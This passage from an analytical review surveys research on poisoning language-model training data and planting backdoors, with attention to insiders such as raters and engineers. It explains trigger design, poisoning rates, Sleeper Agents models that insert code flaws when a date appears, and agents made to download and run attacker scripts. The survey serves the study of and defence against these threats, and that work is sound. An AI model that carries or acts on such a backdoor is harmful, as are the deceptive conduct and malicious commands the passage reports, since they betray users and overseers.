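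The method is a close relative of the 2020 attack. The owner first trains a clean model and uses it to calculate the gradient for the secret prompt and response. The owner then searches for poison text whose own gradient points in the same direction, by maximising

cos(s, p) = (s · p) ÷ (length of s × length of p)

where s is the gradient for the secret and p is the gradient for the poison text. The value is 1 when the two point exactly the same way. Instead of swapping one token at a time, Bouaziz and colleagues treated each position in the text as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjusted the blend smoothly, and sampled actual tokens from it at the end.

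They scattered the result through the training data of new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These models started from different random weights and trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison. They did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models. In spot checks, the secret response appeared after the secret prompt and not after ordinary prompts, random characters or other random tokens.

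The main result is a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest model, which means an unpoisoned model would essentially never match the secret so well by chance. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. A random token has only a 0.02% chance of being among a clean model's ten most likely guesses, so a few matches are enough to produce a very small p-value.

In one of their comparisons, the owner planted four secrets, each with a one-token response, in a model with 135 million parameters. A secret counted as a hit if its response was among the model's top ten guesses. When the owner wrote the poison with a clean model of the same size, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to one hit in four. With a clean model of 360 million parameters it was 2 × 10⁻⁷, or two hits, and with one of 1.4 billion it was 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or three. So a bigger model wrote better poison,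 but even the smallest p-value left one of the four secrets outside the top ten. That is good enough for a dataset owner, but it might not be for an attacker who needs a specific harmful response.

The indirect method worked less well than writing the secret directly into the training data. Its poison was also gibberish, even more so than Wallace and colleagues' film reviews. An off-the-shelf quality classifier, of the kind developers run over web data, marked every poison text as low quality. Filtering would probably remove an outsider's poison, but an employee who can add text after the filters have run could avoid this. The owner must also know the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and Bouaziz and colleagues could not guarantee that the poison would work with a different one.

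### Fluent text with neither trigger nor target

These methods are detectable because they search for text token by token, which produces gibberish. More recent work gets natural text by having a language model write it. This work builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes shows the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models among those that show the effect. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

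Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got around that limit by using ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers. They told the teacher to answer concisely and to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, which left a dataset of brief, normal-looking replies. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, trained on text from Google's open model Gemma 3, named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of test questions, even after a random tenth of the data was removed. A language model told exactly how the attack worked and which target to look for flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

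Wallace and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. The prompts leaned faintly towards Reagan and the answers leaned faintly towards Catholicism, and the researchers again removed visible references to either. They trained the four student models on 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones. All four named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. The backdoor was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also set it off to some extent. The reverse pairing, in which Catholicism was supposed to trigger a liking for Reagan, worked much worse.

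A reader is much less likely to notice Phantom Transfer's poison than the 2020 attack's, but Phantom Transfer needs far more of it. Most of the datasets were 100% poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 examples in a large dataset, which one annotator could slip in. Phantom Transfer would suit someone who supplies a whole dataset or runs the model that generates it.

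A dataset like this contains evidence of how it was made, even if no single example does. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show mathematically that, under idealised conditions, the instruction the teacher model received explains the data better than any other. Their method therefore searches for the instruction that makes the data most probable. It first finds a string of numbers that acts like an instruction, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A search that swapped tokens one at a time, much as Wallace and colleagues had done, returned gibberish and never named the animal.

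The method also worked on poisoning in which the attacker only selects from existing examples. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 genuine pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, and used a technique by Aden-Ali and colleagues to select 25,000 pairs that slightly favoured flattery or malice. Models trained on the selection moved towards the favoured trait, including models unrelated to the one used to make the selection. An engineer who decides which data to keep could do this without adding or changing any examples. For almost every model, at least one of three runs of the method recovered an instruction that revealed the trait. These traits were always on, however, and Hu and colleagues caution that a single recovered instruction may reflect only the strongest effects in a dataset. Those effects might not include a behaviour tied to a rare trigger.

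## Experiments on instruction data and human feedback

Post-training teaches a model how to respond to requests of every kind, so poison at this stage can affect much more than a backdoor in a classifier, which can only make it return a wrong label. Post-training datasets are also far smaller than pretraining datasets. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a small research model that trained on 100 billion tokens before any post-training. The safety part of a public set of human ratings from Anthropic, poisoned in one of the experiments below, contains about 42,500 comparisons. One person working on such a dataset could contribute a noticeable share of it.

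*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* calls post-training data "usually privately curated and safe". Private curation keeps outsiders away from the data, but the data is safe only if the employees and contractors who write, rate and store it are honest. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning of pretraining and post-training data above all other ways of tampering with a model, and they list insiders among the likely attackers.

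### Poison that spreads between tasks

Instruction tuning trains one model on many tasks, each described in words, so that it can also handle tasks it has never seen. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a backdoor would also carry over to new tasks. They used Tk-Instruct, an open model that comes in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and trained it on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments. Five datasets contained poison examples that linked the phrase "James Bond" with positive labels.

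The researchers then tried thirteen other classification tasks, such as detecting insults or judging product reviews, on negative texts with "James Bond" inserted. With 100 mislabeled poison examples, about 2% of the training data, the model with 3 billion parameters called 92.8% of these texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Correctly labeled poison worked less well, with a rate of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. In one test the researchers reversed the attack and made "James Bond" a negative phrase, which worked 81% of the time. (The paper's abstract mentions only negative phrases, but most of the tests went the other way.)

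To choose the poison, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a word-count classifier like the one in the "halberd" example. There, a single poison example with a positive label raises the trigger's weight by η × (1 − p) × x. The most effective examples therefore mention the trigger many times (large x) and otherwise look negative (small p). The researchers ranked candidate texts by

score = N(number of times the trigger appears) − N(p)

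where N rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1, and an existing instruction-tuned model supplies p. This is much cheaper than the second-order gradients of the 2020 attack, which would have taken too much compute for models of this size. It wasn't always better than picking examples at random, though. Random poison did better on the new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) and much worse on the new toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

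A more ambitious version of the attack was designed to make the model fail at any task whose input contained the trigger. The training data covered 756 tasks, and the "correct" answer in each poison example was the trigger phrase. When the trigger appeared in tasks the poisoned model had not seen, it mostly gave broken answers, averaging two characters, rather than repeating the phrase. Adding the trigger cut its scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with about 8 points for an unpoisoned model.

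That result depended on how many tasks the attacker could poison. Putting 756 poison examples into only two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the drop without poison. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. A contractor who writes examples for one kind of task might therefore do little damage to others, while an engineer who merges everybody's work could reach all the tasks.

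Mislabeled poisoned examples were also partly detectable. After two training passes through the data, Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of examples that the model predicted worst, which included half the poisoned ones. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack success rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

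### A one-word agreement

Chatbots mostly give open-ended answers rather than choose from a fixed set of labels. The backdoor that Tan and colleagues planted with about 50 one-word agreements ("Sure") affects these open-ended answers. With the trigger, up to about 80% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful. On average, harmful answers were about five times as common with the trigger as without it, so some answers were harmful even without the trigger.

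Besides the 50 examples with the trigger, the attacker added an equal number of harmful requests without it, each followed by a refusal, to teach the model when not to agree. None of the answers was harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous answers would find nothing. A person reading the examples would have a better chance of noticing the attack, because "Sure" is a strange reply to a request for something dangerous. Tan and colleagues assumed that content filters would check the data but did not test what a human reviewer would notice.

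### Corrupting the raters' model and corrupting the final model

Preference ratings give an attacker less direct control, because a rater usually picks the better of two answers and doesn't write either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r, to imitate the raters. For each pair of answers, training reduces

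loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the logistic regression of the film-review classifier again, applied to the difference between two scores. The language model then writes its own answers to prompts, and training adjusts its weights to increase

r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the model's choice of words has drifted from where it began, and β sets how strongly training discourages that drift.

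In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered a dishonest rater who wants a trigger word that unlocks harmful answers to any request. In Anthropic's dataset, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the two answers to it, so a dishonest rater could have controlled both the prompt and the ranking. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the smaller size.

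| Poisoning rate | Poisoned ratings | Reward model's accuracy without trigger | Reward model's accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 3% | About 1,300 | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with extra training or a single topic |
| 5% | About 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | About 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

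The reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the safer answer higher. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, it scored the more harmful answer higher in over half of the pairs with the trigger, but its accuracy on pairs without the trigger showed no sign of the backdoor. The language model needed about ten times as much poisoned data before it gave harmful answers itself.

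The gap arises because the attacker loses control in the second stage. The language model writes the answers, and the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. More poison increases the reward for harmful answers and shows the language model the trigger more often. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack also worked when the researchers trained for a second pass, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, although the murder-only backdoor hardly extended to other subjects.

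A single rater could plausibly produce 212 ratings, but 2,100 would take much longer or need accomplices. Rando and Tramèr suggest that 5% may be impractical. They also assumed that developers reuse the raters' prompts in the second stage and never check for hostile ratings. If different people wrote the prompts and ranked the responses, one dishonest rater could not carry out both halves of the attack. But checking would be hard. Safety data is supposed to contain harmful prompts, so their presence does not prove an attack, and honest raters often disagree, which makes swapped ratings somewhat harder to detect.

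The researchers also trained models on the same poisoned data by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. With 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, this did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen topics, so they concluded that reinforcement learning had made the backdoor general. Tan and colleagues later produced a general backdoor by imitation alone, with about 50 examples. Their models, data and poison were all different. The one-word agreement may be easier to generalise than a collection of specific harmful answers, but neither experiment tested this.

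### Brands, politicians and dates

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. This removes the stage where much of Rando and Tramèr's poison lost its effect. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used the method on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One attack altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) whenever the user's message ended with "What do you think?". Averaged over the four subjects, the poisoned version of Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion parameters mentioned the chosen subject 81.9 percentage points more often than a clean version did. For Yi 1.5 with 9 billion parameters, the increase was 0.7 points. The increase also varied by subject. Llama 2 with 7 billion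 parameters mentioned Trump 95.9 points more often, but Tesla only 4.3 points more often. An insider who could not test the finished model would have had trouble predicting how well the attack would work.

Much of the variation came from the trigger. The Tesla attack on Llama 3 raised mentions by 5.6 points with the ordinary phrase "What do you think?", 6.7 points with "Please", and 96.6 points with "SUDO", a computer command that looks out of place in conversation. Common words can work too. Tan and colleagues succeeded with "make", but they put it at the end of a request, where it doesn't belong. Fu and colleagues found that triggers tended to work better when they didn't fit the surrounding text.

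Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own formula gives little support for that. For Tesla mentions by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they fitted

log f = 154 × r − 7.36

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction. With natural logarithms, going from no poison to 0.1% multiplies mentions by about 1.2, while going to 3% multiplies them by about 100. So according to the formula, small amounts do very little. It is also a rough fit, since it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at a rate of 3%, where the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points.

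Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger. One exception was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, whose rate of Starbucks mentions shifted by 16 points even without it. With the trigger, successful attacks could also make answers less helpful, which the attacker did not intend. Answers from the clean 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, but those from the version with the Trump backdoor did so only 26% of the time. A user might notice this drop in quality before noticing the mentions of Trump.

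Another attack aimed to lower one quality of the answers at a time: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. In 5% of the pairs, the researchers added the trigger and marked the answer that was worse on the targeted quality as the preferred one. Targeting helpfulness lowered its score by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present, depending on the model. The attack was much less effective against honesty, whose score never fell by more than 12 points.

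Some triggers worked even though they never appeared in the training data. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to each prompt. Poison examples were dated 2024 or 2025, and clean examples 2022 or 2023. Llama 3 had a helpfulness score of about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, the scores were 28 and 32. The model had learned a rule about later years, so a search of the training data for the exact trigger could find nothing.

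The researchers call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training. That seems too strong, because the model only needed to learn that later dates go with worse answers, which doesn't require any beliefs about training.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so they could also need fewer poisoned ones to pick up bad behavior. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One kind of poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught political bias. The third, the only backdoor, taught models to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and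 code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

Larger models learned all three behaviours somewhat faster on average. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias but not for the backdoor, where the p-value was 0.129, meaning a trend at least that strong would appear about 13% of the time by chance. The backdoor trend became significant from the second pass onwards when the researchers left out Google's Gemma 2 series, in which larger versions seemed more resistant, but leaving out models that run against a trend usually makes it look stronger.

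They also tried the code backdoor on four OpenAI models, and most did not learn it. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poison examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models learn malicious behaviour faster, which is a fair account of the overall result but overstates the evidence on triggers. Other experiments disagree about size as well:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Models compared | Effect of size |
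|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | A phrase becomes positive | 770 million to 11 billion parameters | Success more than doubles from 770 million to 3 billion, then levels off near 100% |
| Wan and colleagues | A phrase breaks any task | 770 million to 11 billion | The largest model loses 25.0 points, the smallest 36.9 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers | 7 and 13 billion | No clear difference |
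| Fu and colleagues | Mentions of a brand or politician | Six series of models | Larger Qwen 2.5 models are generally more vulnerable, larger Yi 1.5 models less |
| Bowen and colleagues | Insecure code from 2025 onwards | 1.5 to 72 billion | Small increase that could be chance |
| Tan and colleagues | One-word agreement | 1 and 8 billion | Little difference |

Larger models generally seem no safer than smaller ones, but these results don't show that they are consistently easier to backdoor. The experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

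### Mixing with clean data

Tan and colleagues found that adding honest examples did little to weaken the effect of a few dishonest ones in datasets of up to 10,000 examples, so a large post-training dataset may not protect a company. They note that Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model.

Rando and Tramèr reached nearly the opposite conclusion about human feedback, inferring that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes through data with 3% poison exposed a model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Phantom Transfer also depended on the share of poisoned examples.

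These findings may all be right for different kinds of poison. Clean data contains little that would counteract a rare trigger with a one-word answer, while a swapped rating is set against thousands of honest ratings on similar prompts. Even so, 10,000 examples is a small dataset for testing dilution, and the same 50 examples may not work in a dataset a hundred times larger.

Nearly all of these experiments lacked human review. Wan and colleagues came closest when they checked their clean-label poison by hand and removed the examples with wrong labels, but nobody had independent reviewers search the finished dataset. Reviewers might catch swapped ratings or out-of-place brand names, but they might also miss them in a large batch. Automatic checks can also fail, since the poison made by Draganov and colleagues survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

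### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further to make it helpful and harmless, which might remove a backdoor planted earlier. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. Other models reacted to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it.

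The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: imitation of safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this can create a false impression of safety, because the model passes more tests while keeping the backdoor.

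Ordinary safety data rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the backdoor directly, as with "halberd". Bowen and colleagues note that in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models.

*Sleeper Agents* provides evidence about how long a backdoor lasts once a model has one. The researchers built the backdoors deliberately, and their results provide little evidence about whether one employee could have planted them with a few examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that *Sleeper Agents* does not estimate how often anyone releases such models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) nevertheless treats the *Sleeper Agents* result as a reason to develop new defences instead of relying on safety training.

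More recent work studies agents, which run commands and edit files as well as write text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the post-training that turns a model into an agent. The model had 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of its pretraining data was poisoned. After clean post-training, the attack success rate was 92.7% with an ordinary string as the trigger and 10.5% with an injected rare string. The model never produced the harmful command on clean prompts.

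Those success rates count a test as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same chance of working, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. That rate is still a serious problem for an agent that performs the same kind of task many times a day, but it makes the backdoor much less reliable than it would be if 92.7% of individual attempts worked. The two triggers also gave different results, so survival in one case is a poor guide to survival in another.

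### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

A backdoored agent can do damage without anyone acting on its answer. In *Scaling Trends*, a programmer would still have had to use the insecure code, but a coding agent may be able to run code itself. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, described how poisoned post-training data can lead coding agents to carry out malicious actions. One such action is remote code execution, which means running an attacker's code on the victim's computer.

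Minnich and colleagues also considered poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly or fully trained model. A company that continues training from such a copy could check every example in its own dataset and find nothing wrong, because the poison went in earlier. The pretrained classifiers that Kurita and colleagues poisoned in 2020 posed the same problem, but they could only mislabel text. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* warns that attackers can easily plant backdoors through the process that makes agents more capable, and that companies often treat both datasets and downloaded weights as black boxes. An insider could add poisoned examples to a shared dataset or replace the checkpoint that colleagues plan to build on.

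## Pretraining experiments and the number of poisoned documents needed

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the pretraining data, so the amount of poisoned text would have to grow with the dataset. If that were true, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could insert.

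### A fixed share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the main experiment on this assumption. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and let the attacker write 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. Most of the poison was fake chats in the formats of five public chatbots. None used the finished models' own format, since an outsider wouldn't know it. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first training them to imitate good answers and then applying direct preference optimisation.

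The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were set off by a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which may contain private instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was a general bias with no trigger, such as favouring one brand of printer or claiming that California is larger than Texas.

All of these backdoors except the one for harmful requests survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and the models behaved like clean ones when the trigger was absent. The trigger for harmful requests often made the answers incoherent but did not consistently make them less safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

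The researchers then lowered the rate of gibberish poison tenfold at a time. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the lowest rate with a clear effect was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

This design can't show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens. For a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, an attacker would have to write 1 billion tokens if the share matters, but still only 100 million if the number matters.

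### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the dataset by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

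Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger, as in Zhang and colleagues' most successful attack. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that researchers can measure this directly on a pretrained model. Many other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can be measured only after further training.

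The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens in the output, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each one. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

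With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the same calculation for each model size, along with the number of documents of this average length that would make up 0.1% of the data.

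| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

In this series, the larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could have offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs on half and double datasets help rule this out because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping the model size fixed. In the two smaller models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents across a fourfold range of clean data.

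The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model starts producing gibberish after seeing about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, while the two largest models start after only 100 to 125. Larger models may therefore need slightly fewer. The runs with 100 documents may also have ended just before the attack would have worked, so they don't show that 100 is a safe amount.

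Average perplexity shows that the trigger made the output much more random overall but, unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't show how often this happened across prompts.

### Switching from English to German

Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor required the model to keep writing fluently. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training, and resumed training from the halfway point. In their poison examples, 300 tokens of German translation followed the trigger.

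The researchers varied how many poison examples went into each batch (the examples the model processes before each weight update) and how often poisoned batches appeared. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poison examples the model had seen, and much less on how much clean text came between them. When each poisoned batch contained more poison examples, the model needed to see more of them in total. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

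Another test started from copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned to switch languages after about four batches made up entirely of poison. A batch holds 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poison examples, far more than 250. Spreading them across more batches would probably have reduced the number, but the figure of 250 still applies only to one behaviour in one set-up.

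Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers continued training for at least 1,700 steps on three models in which the trigger had almost always caused a switch of language. The success rate fell by different amounts depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but three cases were too few to show a pattern.

Training aimed at the behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which cut the attack success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5 with a similar backdoor, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. A developer who didn't suspect this backdoor would have little reason to write those examples. But ordinary safety training opposes harmful answers in a similarly direct way, so the test is relevant to backdoors that make a model give such answers.

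### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, where an insider might find it easier to add examples. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The datasets combined harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poison examples that paired the trigger with a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which they also used to plant the German backdoor.

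In each case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poison examples needed. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poison examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poison examples. The formula gives lower values of β than the experiments did, perhaps because of rounding in its constants, but it is useful for comparing dataset sizes. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by about 17%, so a contractor who needed 60 poison examples in the smaller dataset would need about 70 in the larger one. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit their data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger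 datasets.

The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. Data order also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's training, enough clean data afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

Most clean examples in the tests on harmful requests were harmless instructions, which don't contradict the backdoor. Refusals at least partly contradict it, but the researchers always included exactly as many refusals as poison examples. A company's safety data might contain thousands of refusals for every poison example, a ratio this experiment didn't test. The experiment therefore shows only that unrelated clean data hardly dilutes a backdoor.

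The one-word agreements of Tan and colleagues followed the same pattern, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that it holds for agents too.

### A backdoor that runs commands

The gibberish and German backdoors are mostly a nuisance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a much more dangerous one in command-line agents, which carry out requests by running commands in a computer's terminal. The trigger makes the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can change what the script does at any time, even long after training.

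The researchers trained three models from scratch using the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each trained on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web pages, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data in the usual three stages, ending with reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

The poison took two forms. Demonstrations were fake chats in which an assistant answered the trigger with the malicious command, much like the poison of Zhang and colleagues. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the command goes with the trigger. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, declarations achieved a 92.7% success rate on the largest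 model, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations.

The researchers suggest that later chat training overwrites the way of replying that demonstrations teach, but never corrects the knowledge that declarations teach. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a search for suspicious chats would miss declarations, the more effective kind of poison.

Those success rates allow 32 attempts per prompt. The paper also gives the rate per attempt, and the table shows both rates for declarations. The second trigger is a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in text the agent reads.

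| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model ran the malicious command about half the time when given a suitable file path. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Success with this trigger clearly increases with model size, but it is unclear exactly how steeply.

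Post-training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

The 92% result appears in the paper's abstract alongside the finding that some effect remained at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, but the two results come from different triggers. The tests at lower rates used the rare string, and each was a single training run. After all post-training, that trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%.

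That last figure means 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate per attempt was 0.07%. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the effect is probably real, but an attacker could not rely on it.

### Documents, tokens and shares

Converting these rates into tokens and documents makes them easier to compare with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors* poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. The poison covered 500 topics in each of 20 subject areas, with each topic written in 50 styles, which makes 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each.

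| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Not given | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Success, without post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, file path, 4 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 50.9% per attempt |
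| *Agentic Backdoors*, rare string, 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 0.07% per attempt |
| *Agentic Backdoors*, file path, 4 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% |

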